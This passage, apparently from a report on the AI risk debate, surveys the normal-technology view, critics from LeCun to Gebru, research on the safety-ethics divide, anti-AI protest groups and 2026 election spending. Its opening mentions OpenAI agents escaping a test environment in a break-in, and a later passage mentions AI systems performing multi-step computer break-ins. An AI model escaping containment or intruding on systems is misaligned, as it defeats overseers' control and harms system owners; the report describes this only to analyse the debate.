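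The Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment, is awkward for this view. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that it calls for better security, not a new theory of AI. But an agent can break into a computer whose owner never chose to use it. Slow diffusion is a good reason to expect gradual changes in jobs and growth, but a much weaker reason to expect few accidents or attacks.

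### Resilience instead of restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan accept this point about attacks in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal. By their account, he agreed with them about the economy but thought AI's dangers abnormal enough to justify stopping companies from selling some products. They reply that the danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability, and that governments can shift the balance by building resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover.

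A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so email filters and browser warnings protect people better than a model trained to refuse. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend defending against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials. They want to defend against hacking by helping schools, hospitals and power grids test their own systems and by paying people who report software flaws.

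They think restricting the models themselves would achieve little. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and openly published models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would need more and more control over what people may build and publish. Their best precedent is automated tools for finding software flaws. These tools outperformed unaided people years ago and anyone could download them, but defenders gained more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems.

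A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to repair their systems, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could help in this way. They also admit a practical weakness in their own plan. Resilience requires legislators, agencies and local bodies to work together for years, and the American government isn't good at that. If it doesn't improve, the choice may be between an imperfect restriction and very little protection.

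### What Narayanan says now

In September 2025 the pair published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, partly to correct new supporters who had adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them. They argued that one product shouldn't change anyone's view of where AI is going. By the same standard, one impressive model doesn't refute them, but some of their specific predictions can be tested.

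They predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and world-championship debaters in experiments with 6,923 people. The AI was reliably more persuasive, and about three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

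This weakens the reasoning behind the prediction but doesn't refute it, because the essay had already noted that people often give to charity voluntarily. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that human persuaders were already near the limit of what is possible and that speed matters in few real tasks. In the experiments, the AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. Coached experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length.

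In a July 2026 keynote to machine learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) stated a condition on the framework more clearly, defending it "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. In the 2025 essay, the argument from slow diffusion was supposed to hold however fast the methods improved. He takes self-improvement seriously but doesn't think any laboratory result will suddenly put everyone out of work. He acknowledged that programmers and AI researchers were having to adapt first. In October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), he was still comparing AI with earlier revolutionary technologies.

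The AI Futures Project, where Daniel Kokotajlo now works, bases its reply on the same exception. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it expects recursive self-improvement to begin within 2 to 10 years and to produce systems for which the supposed limits no longer matter. Both sides therefore agree that recursive self-improvement could prove Narayanan wrong. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up makes it look closer than it did in 2025, though faster research isn't the same as recursive self-improvement.

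### LeCun's technical objection

Yann LeCun told the Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that fears of AI destroying humanity were "complete B.S." He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, and was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years. He accepts that machines will eventually surpass people but doesn't think language models will. He argues that a system trained mainly to predict text lacks a working model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and that a cat is ahead of it in these respects.

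Yann LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would build "world models", which learn to predict how a situation will change and what effects an action will have. He thinks developers can give such systems fixed objectives and guardrails. He also thinks the wish to dominate comes from human evolution, not from intelligence, so an intelligent machine needn't have it.

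The results of 2026 have made part of LeCun's argument hard to defend. Systems built on language models have proved hundreds of mathematical theorems and carried out multi-step computer break-ins, which is hard to do without some kind of planning. LeCun may still be right that these systems understand physical objects poorly, and if so, they will transform factories more slowly than mathematics. His reassurance about motives is less convincing, because MIRI's argument doesn't depend on AI wishing to dominate. Fixed objectives also don't help much if nobody knows how to specify safe ones.

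### The AI ethics critique

Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender come from AI ethics, a field that grew out of evidence about systems already in use. For example, researchers had found that a health-care algorithm referred too few Black patients for extra help. When Gebru, Bender and their co-authors rejected the 2023 pause letter, they argued that the harm comes from what companies do, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power. In their view, focusing on imaginary future minds excused those companies from responsibility.

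The critics also say that talk of extinction is good for AI companies' business. It can make a company's product sound very powerful, help the company present itself as the expert governments need, and steer regulators towards future models and away from the one it sells today. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that rich countries' focus on extinction can hide who is already suffering, and points to misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's language models.

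The claim that AI companies promote fear of extinction because it benefits them fits the companies whose heads signed the 2023 extinction statement better than it fits Meta or Andreessen Horowitz. If that fear were simply good for the industry, investors would have little reason to fight it. David Sacks, who wanted fewer rules, made almost the same accusation against Anthropic as critics who want more rules. Some executives may well benefit from the fear and also believe in the danger.

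### TESCREAL

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that accelerationists and pessimists belong to the same intellectual family, which they call the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Supporters of the first four hope to transform humanity with technology, build superhuman intelligence or spread into space.

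Gebru and Torres trace the bundle back to early eugenics, the attempt to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children, partly because both rank people by intelligence. They also compare it to a religion in which superintelligence brings either utopia or apocalypse. On their account, fear of the apocalypse gives believers a reason to build superintelligence before anyone else does.

Some of these links are well documented. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and Yudkowsky took part in the Extropians' mailing list. MIRI began as an attempt to speed up superintelligence. The thesis also helps explain why people who feared AI went on to found companies that build it.

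The movements grouped under the acronym TESCREAL have different origins, however. Russian cosmism began with Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Orthodox Christian who hoped to resurrect the dead. Effective altruism owes much more to Peter Singer's arguments about famine than to cosmism. In 2023 the sociologist James Hughes, a transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh objected that the TESCREAL thesis ignores left-wing futurists and resembles a conspiracy theory. Fear of AI also has sources outside these movements. Norbert Wiener wrote his warning in 1960, and Hinton and Bengio became alarmed late in careers spent on neural networks.

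Even an accurate account of where a group's ideas came from wouldn't show whether the danger is real, because people whose ideas have bad origins can still make correct predictions. It is also a poor guide to what the group's members want now. Yudkowsky and Verdon both fit the description, but Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban on the AI that Verdon wants built sooner.

### Two fields that rarely meet

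*Mind the Gap!*, a 2025 study of safety and ethics research, measured how separate the two fields are. It covered 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. The researchers used the papers' vocabulary to class each author as safety, ethics or mixed, then looked at who had co-written papers, counting only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. 83.1% of co-authorship ties were between authors in the same field. If authors had chosen co-authors at random, the figure would have been about 50%.

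The headline figure seems to exclude mixed authors, who make up 51% of the 4,564, because it matches the study's separate results for safety and ethics exactly when they are left out. People who work only on safety therefore seldom write with people who work only on ethics, but about half of the regular authors have published work that touches on both. The study also finds that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields, and concludes that the connection is fragile. But that share was still 53% after the researchers shuffled the labels at random, so most of this concentration would exist without any divide.

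Silva compared the harms studied in AI safety and AI ethics research. Papers focused on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, which only kept pace with ethics research, while safety's share of conference papers grew rapidly. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race in their titles or abstracts, and none named Black communities. This is partly because Silva's rules usually counted work on social bias in language models as ethics. But several studies found that safety researchers' own tools, including toxicity filters and alignment training, harm racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English, and the studies themselves presented these faults as ethics problems.

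Both fields have an interest in fixing such faults. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for common ground in 3,555 papers, about half from each field. They had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two sets of concerns. They checked a sample themselves. By this measure, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. That isn't always a fault, since a paper about a model's internal circuits may have no reason to discuss discrimination. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's approach outright, 26 of them from ethics.

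The fields do share several problems. Researchers in both doubt that benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, want to know how models reach their answers, and study how to give AI systems human values. Papers that cover both fields largely agree that competition between developers undermines precautions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest joint work on safeguards that interfere with each other, for example when reducing toxic language makes a model treat marginalised groups worse. Some people from the two camps have also marched together.

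### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some prominent people worried about extinction have spoken as if that concern competes with concern about present harms. In an interview quoted by Silva, Max Tegmark said that once everyone is extinct, all other issues "cease to even matter". If the public or politicians think this way, attention to extinction could leave the victims of present harms worse off.

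Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make the public less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Different groups read headlines about AI catastrophe, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophe throughout.

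One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it didn't appear in the larger third experiment. The studies are good evidence that a few headlines don't distract ordinary readers, but they can't show how years of such coverage affect journalists, funders or legislators, who must choose which subjects get their limited time and money.

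There is little sign that ethics research has shrunk. Silva counted 318 ethics papers in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025, and their share of all accepted papers stayed between 5% and 7%. But their share fell at the machine learning and language conferences, where safety research grew fastest. Nobody knows how much ethics research there would have been without the boom in safety research.

The critics have better evidence from institutions. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Most frontier companies' safety frameworks also have no threshold for discrimination, though Silva notes that Nvidia's and Cohere's cover it. These choices show that an official definition of safety can leave out present harms, but not that fear of extinction was the reason, since Britain's stated priorities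 were national security and crime.

Safety researchers reply that concern about one danger usually helps with the others. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, cites Hoes and Gilardi's results in support. The argument is stronger for some policies, such as giving outside auditors access to a model so they can look for both discrimination and dangerous abilities, than for budgets, since a grant for one kind of research can't pay for the other. Kapoor and Narayanan say that people on both sides of the "normal technology" dispute support transparency, auditing and legal protection for independent safety researchers. As of May 2026, the two had yet to see concrete federal action on any of these measures.

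Campaigners worried about extinction may also need to raise other concerns about AI more than their critics suppose. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group.

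## Protest groups and public campaigns

Protest organisers have to choose which of these worries to campaign on. They all want AI companies to slow down or accept more control, but they disagree about why, for how long, and what would count as success.

| Group | Began | Main demand | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Open letters and media campaigns |
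| PauseAI | 2023 | A worldwide pause under a treaty | Lawful protest |
| ControlAI | 2023 | A ban on superintelligence | Lobbying legislators |
| StopAI | 2024 | A permanent ban on AGI | Civil disobedience |
| Pull the Plug | Late 2025 | Citizens' assemblies with legal force | Marches and public meetings |
| Stop the AI Race | 2026 | A halt to the race between AI companies | Rallies in San Francisco |
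| Irreplaceable | August 2026 | A freeze on AI development, and federal laws | Walkouts with partner groups |

### What each group wants

The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, which is now active in more than 14 countries. It wants an international agency to decide when developers can safely build more powerful systems. Under its proposal, a large enough group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman system, which would give countries afraid of being left out some bargaining power. PauseAI mostly relies on MIRI for the details of a treaty.

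The British branch's director, Joseph Miller, put its total costs at about £100,000 a year in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), and at that point he had no money beyond the end of June. He has said that about 20 volunteers give more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and that perhaps 100 reliably turn up when asked. PauseAI US is a separate organisation.

The Future of Life Institute has far more money than PauseAI UK. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million on paper, some 5,000 times what it costs to run PauseAI UK for a year. The institute doesn't need large street protests, because it can pay for advertising and get famous people to sign its letters.

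ControlAI's staff meet members of parliament, explain the risk of extinction from AI and ask them to support its campaign in public. The group was already campaigning in London before the British government's 2023 summit (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023). By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

StopAI's members break the law on purpose and accept arrest. They have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and one of the group's founders went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in September 2025. That November an investigator from the city's public defender's office walked onto a theatre stage to hand Sam Altman a subpoena for the protesters' trial. Breaking the law gets a handful of people a lot of attention, but few supporters with jobs and families will risk a criminal record.

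Pull the Plug focuses mainly on harms AI is already causing. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, started it with Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The group wants assemblies of ordinary citizens to make legally binding decisions about how AI should develop. Despite the group's name, its *Let People Control AI* asks for regulation and democratic control, and an assembly could in principle vote for faster AI development.

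Irreplaceable is the newest group and has the broadest base. Its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national trade unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the 18 partners it recruited for its "Freeze AI Now" walkout on 20 October 2026, including National Nurses United, the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement (a climate group) and Public Citizen (a consumer group). Stop the AI Race is one of the few partners that focus mainly on AI.

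### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

This is a much larger demand than the 2023 call for a six-month pause, and unlike that year's one-sentence extinction statement, it includes a specific policy. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the extinction statement, but none of them signed this one.

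Hinton, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak did sign. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, signed too. Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the businessman Richard Branson and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, were also among the early signatories. More than 100,000 people eventually added their names.

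The range of signatories is impressive, but the short statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, how to measure public support, or which models come close enough to superintelligence for the ban to apply. One signatory could believe the ban should stop today's largest training runs, while another believes it needn't affect any system now planned. The list of signatories is good evidence that opposition to superintelligence crosses party lines, but weaker evidence that support for a particular law would too.

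### From two people to about a thousand

Miller went to the first PauseAI protest in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. "There were just the two of us," he told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. In October 2023, PauseAI and its allies used *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* to advertise protests in seven places in six countries.

| Date | Protest | Reported attendance |
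|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI UK's first, London | 2 |
| November 2023 and May 2024 | PauseAI UK | About 20 each |
| June 2025 | PauseAI UK, outside Google DeepMind | A few dozen, or about 75 |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, London | About 300 |
| 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 20 October 2026 | Freeze AI Now, outside OpenAI | About two dozen |
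| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI rally | About 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion, London | Hundreds |
| 5 December 2026 | PauseAI Sweden, Stockholm | Several hundred |

Most of these figures are rough guesses. The Stockholm figure, for example, comes from Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026), an AI-written summary of Swedish news reports.

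The march of 28 February shows how much such figures can vary. PauseAI (2026) announced "more than 300" marchers. Transformer estimated 300 at the peak and reported Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including the assembly that followed. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered marching with "thousands". In *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, Evans (2026), a much less sympathetic columnist, saw a group of 100 activists at what seems to have been the same event.

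Most of these figures are compatible. Evans was describing the warm-up rally, which latecomers would have missed, and Pull the Plug counted everyone who took part at any time. "Thousands" is almost certainly wrong, since both organisers had an incentive to report a bigger crowd and neither did. Another participant, in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, also estimated the crowd at a few hundred.

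Miller says that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests has doubled "approximately every 7 months". A commenter on his post doubted this after going through the earlier turnouts. Attendance grew from 20 people in November 2023 to 300 in February 2026, which is a doubling every 6.9 months and closely matches Miller's claim. But Miller also says that only half of the February marchers came with PauseAI. If only those 150 people are counted, the doubling time rises to 9.3 months. If all 300 are counted and the starting point is the two people who protested in 2023, it falls to four or five months.

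A handful of protests is too few to show which figure is right. Attendance hardly changed between November 2023 and May 2024, and it was low in February 2025, when Miller was busy and put less work into organising. Turnout therefore depends partly on how much work a few organisers do. Miller has since said that nobody should take the seven months seriously as a specific number.

The later protests test his claim better, because he made it before they happened. Growth at his rate would have turned 300 people into about 715 by 21 November. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that PauseAI's rally that day drew around 1,000. If that's right, attendance grew faster than he claimed. But Mills doesn't say who counted or which city the rally was in, so it may not belong in a series of British protests.

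When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI might kill everyone, tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI UK within days, Foot reported. Volunteers organised an emergency protest. One of them, Laiba Rehman, had put her astrophysics degree on hold because she thinks AI could cause extinction within two years, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*.

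Even so, a crowd of 1,000 would be at most one in twenty of those who had signed up. Signing up takes only a click, and people lose interest as news stories fade. Miller's most ambitious scenario is a march of a million people through Westminster. If turnout doubled every seven months, growing from 1,000 to a million would take until 2032, and he expects an AI disaster to prompt most of them to march.

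Crowds in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, stayed small even after Coxon's warning. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported about two dozen protesters nine days after the warning. KQED reported about as many outside OpenAI's office in October, but that was only one site of a walkout across 50 cities and college campuses, and nobody seems to have published a national total. Both San Francisco events were also on working days, while the marches that drew hundreds in London and Stockholm were on Saturdays.

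### Who is in the crowd?

At the February march, a woman in a group of picture-book authors and illustrators carried a flag reading "AI is the thief of everything". She told Transformer that AI was scraping their work and replacing them. A musician suggested licences for legitimate uses of AI. Others talked about water and data centres. One man with a master's degree in computational intelligence worried about ending up as a paperclip, a reference to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips destroys humanity to make more of them.

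Thirty-five people came to the march of 5 December by coach from north Devon, where the company XLinks plans a huge data centre near Great Torrington. In *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, Royle (2026) quotes a farmer and councillor who fears for the water supply after a year of drought. XLinks says its cooling system won't drain local supplies.

These people can march together, but a government could satisfy most of them without satisfying the rest. The Devon campaigners would win if XLinks built its data centre somewhere else. Illustrators might settle for payment and a right to refuse. Neither result would do much to prevent a superintelligence. But a global pause on frontier training would leave today's image generators running, and the illustrators would still lose commissions to them.

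The official demand in February was narrower than any of this. PauseAI asked the head of every AI company to support a pause "in principle", meaning that they would stop if everyone else stopped at the same time and independent auditors verified it. PauseAI says Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has already agreed. A chief executive can agree without delaying any training runs. Agreement might still be useful, because companies often justify carrying on by saying that their rivals wouldn't stop.

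Some marchers disliked the speeches at their own protest. *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* criticizes the speakers' "Doomer anti AGI rhetoric" as hype for the technology. But another participant, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, thought most of the speeches sounded like generic attacks on big technology companies and mentioned extinction only occasionally.

The main argument for an alliance is that it would bring in more people. After two years PauseAI UK was attracting only dozens, while a joint march drew 300. Lurken told Transformer that campaigners don't have to choose between present and future harms. *One year of PauseAI UK* treats fear for jobs as a step towards fear of extinction, which makes sense if people who come for one reason stay to hear about the other. Legislators may also listen more to nurses, artists and farmers than to another group of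 programmers.

A bigger movement may end up asking for something its founders don't want. Miller relies on PauseAI's name to keep the demand fixed, and he wants the group to stay strictly non-partisan. Staying non-partisan is hard in a coalition with Extinction Rebellion or the Sunrise Movement, because people on the right may decide that slowing AI down is a left-wing cause. The Future of Life Institute avoided this problem by asking Bannon and Rice to agree on only one demand. It is harder to limit a march to one demand, because participants bring their own signs.

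By the end of the year the two London groups were leading separate events two weeks apart. *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull The Plug's form for the December march, offered climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs, but people worried about extinction had to tick "Other".

Irreplaceable has put extinction at the centre of a campaign about jobs and the climate. On its walkout page, it quotes Amodei, Altman, Coxon and researchers still at Anthropic and OpenAI on the danger, and declares that people will not give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for AI profits. Critics such as Gebru have long said that talk of extinction serves the companies, but Irreplaceable uses the companies' own warnings to campaign against them.

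### Threats and violence

In November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside after learning of a possible threat from a man once associated with StopAI, Wired reported. The man was one of StopAI's founders. The group said he had assaulted a member who wouldn't give him access to its money and had made statements renouncing non-violence. It cut ties with him and warned the police and OpenAI.

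A more serious attack followed on 10 April 2026. Federal prosecutors allege that a 20-year-old from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco before dawn, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. According to the criminal complaint, he was carrying a document that warned of extinction from AI and listed the names and addresses of executives and investors. PauseAI condemned the attack. The suspect had posted a few dozen messages on its public chat server, and PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence.

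Earlier that week someone had fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a local data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". So fear of extinction isn't the only grievance that can lead to violence, but it raises a special problem because, if AI really is about to kill everyone, attacking the people who build it could look like self-defence.

The protest groups reject that reasoning. Miller writes of an "absolute commitment to non-violence", and Pull the Plug also describes itself as non-violent. Besides being wrong, violence would almost certainly fail, since a company with thousands of employees would carry on without its chief executive, and its rivals would keep working too. It would also make the public less willing to listen. These arguments hold however high the risk of extinction is, but a desperate person may not consider them. Groups that tell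 the public the world may end soon therefore have a particular duty to tell people not to respond with violence.

They have a financial reason too, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund won't fund people who advocate violence. That rule still leaves room for civil disobedience, such as blocking a door, which is illegal but not violent.

### Has protest changed policy?

Nobody seems to have separated the effect of AI protests from that of other events at the time. The best claim of success concerns Google. In 2025 TIME reported that the company hadn't given Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. PauseAI UK protested outside Google DeepMind's office in June, and in August it published an open letter from over 60 British politicians accusing the company of failing to keep its safety commitments. A few months later, Google gave the institute early access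 to Gemini 3 Pro.

The campaign may well have contributed, because it asked for something specific and easy to grant that would have been embarrassing to refuse twice. But Google might have done the same without it, and the politicians' letter probably mattered more than the few dozen protesters outside.

PauseAI UK has also had some influence in Parliament. It helped to organise a debate on AI safety in December 2025 and drafted some of the speeches. One MP has since tabled an amendment that the group wrote to a cyber security bill. But only two MPs and one peer came when it held a screening in Parliament of a documentary about AI legislation. In February 2026 PauseAI complained that the British government had not passed a new law on AI safety or even held a consultation.

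The government's tone changed in September. On the day PauseAI UK protested outside Downing Street, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, said ministers needed to "heed the warnings" of those "at the forefront" of developing AI. She was referring to people inside the industry, and Coxon's resignation explains her remarks better than the protest does. Amodei likewise cited hacking incidents and faster AI research, rather than public protests, as his reasons for wanting a slowdown.

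On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in the United States to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. The walkout took place almost seven weeks later, so it can't have caused the announcement, although earlier campaigning may have helped. Local campaigns against data centres have a more immediate target, but they can also lose. A campaigner from east London told the December rally that a minister had pushed through a data centre in Brick Lane despite objections from residents and the local council.

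Irreplaceable is inspired by the nuclear freeze movement, which drew about a million people to New York's Central Park on 12 June 1982. On its website, Irreplaceable says that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". Neither government ever adopted the freeze, and the two countries did not sign the treaty scrapping their intermediate-range missiles until five years later, under a new Soviet leader. Historians still disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve. The Central Park crowd was about a thousand times the size of PauseAI's November rally.

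## Election spending and public opinion

People on both sides of the AI debate spent heavily on the American elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums to support or attack candidates, provided it doesn't give them money or coordinate its spending with them. It has to name its donors, but a donor can be a non-profit that keeps its own donors secret.

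### Two networks with different aims

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state AI laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. The super PAC spends through Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. It gave each $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

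A few months later, two former members of Congress founded the non-profit Public First Action to oppose it. Public First Action is tied to three super PACs: Public First, Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats) and Defending Our Values (for Republicans). The network wants stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something better.

Public First's best-known supporter is Anthropic, which gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that the company had forbidden spending the money on campaign advertising, which journalists had at first assumed it would fund. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law against political contributions by government contractors. When it announced the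 second gift, Anthropic (2026) said neither could be used "to influence the election of any candidate" at any level of government.

Anthropic gives money to Public First Action for education, but this restriction limits the group's election activity less than it seems to. The group ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking people to call him about AI safeguards. This may legally count as education because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote. A non-profit of this kind also can't make election campaigns its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that campaigns must be less than half of its spending. Each dollar Anthropic gives for education therefore lets the group spend almost a dollar of other donors' money on elections. Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy in the second quarter, and the public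 doesn't know who donated that money. Some of Anthropic's leaders and staff also gave directly to the Public First super PAC, including $1 million from Dario Amodei.

### How much they spent

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by Molly White. This is consistent with her *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026), which puts combined spending by the cryptocurrency and AI industries at $250 million, $170.5 million of it from crypto.

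Several earlier totals are much lower, mainly because they count spending only up to an earlier date. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) covers only the two big networks. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) uses figures from OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign money. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) relies on a count by Transformer. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a total for the networks' primary campaigns.

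| Count | Period | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC | To the end of June | The two networks | At least $44m |
| Rogelberg | To late June | AI super PACs, including smaller ones | Over $50m |
| WYSU | To mid-July | AI-focused super PACs | $43.3m |
| Sledge | Primaries | The two networks | $50.7m |
| White | To election day | All AI super PACs | $79m |

The different dates don't fully explain the differences between the figures, since the mid-July figure is lower than both June figures. The three also differ on how much the groups favouring safeguards had spent. Most of the $28 million difference between the last two rows must be general election spending or money from smaller groups. None of these totals includes spending on state elections, where Meta funds its own super PACs.

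By the summer, the networks had raised far more than they had spent. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, and Public First Action reported $80 million by the end of June. Adding money raised to money spent would count the same dollars twice.

Outside groups reported spending $3.69 billion on House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). The AI groups accounted for about 2% of that, but they could spend enough to dominate a single race.

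### The fight over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a state legislator, ran in the 23 June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, which covers much of Manhattan. He had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which makes AI companies report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. The group had come to support the final version of the act, after the governor weakened it, but objected to the stricter version Bores had wanted.

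Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, and a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen added $3.3 million. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who got 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also campaigned on AI safety. He said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either of the "big AI companies".

The $8 million spent against Bores may not have caused his defeat in the primary. His supporters had more than twice as much. Lasher was already the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind him. The attacks may even have helped Bores by making him better known. One campaigner told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that the backlash had brought Bores "within a few thousand votes" of winning. One result can't show whether the advertisements reduced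 his vote or increased it.

The race shows that spending against a supporter of regulation doesn't always produce a representative who opposes it. Leading the Future may have had another aim, to frighten other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly "sending a signal to other politicians". If he is right, the best evidence of success would be legislators dropping AI bills they had planned to introduce, which outsiders would rarely notice. A news article republished by Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, cites a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy who thought the network was unlikely to attack another candidate this way.

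In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate race after the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill.

### Why the win rates mislead

By the end of June, 25 of the 26 candidates Leading the Future had supported in completed primaries had won, as had 10 of the 11 supported by Public First Action. The two groups have conflicting aims, but both could win more than 90% of the time by mostly choosing candidates who would have won anyway.

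Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, claimed a success rate of about 92%. White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, finds that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Someone who bet on every favourite and tossed a coin for the rest would have done about as well. Supporting a near-certain winner can still earn goodwill, but the win doesn't show that the money changed the result.

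Crypto and AI super PACs together got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91%, according to White's *Election results*. But only 72% of their primary money was on the winning side, because they spent more on each race they might lose.

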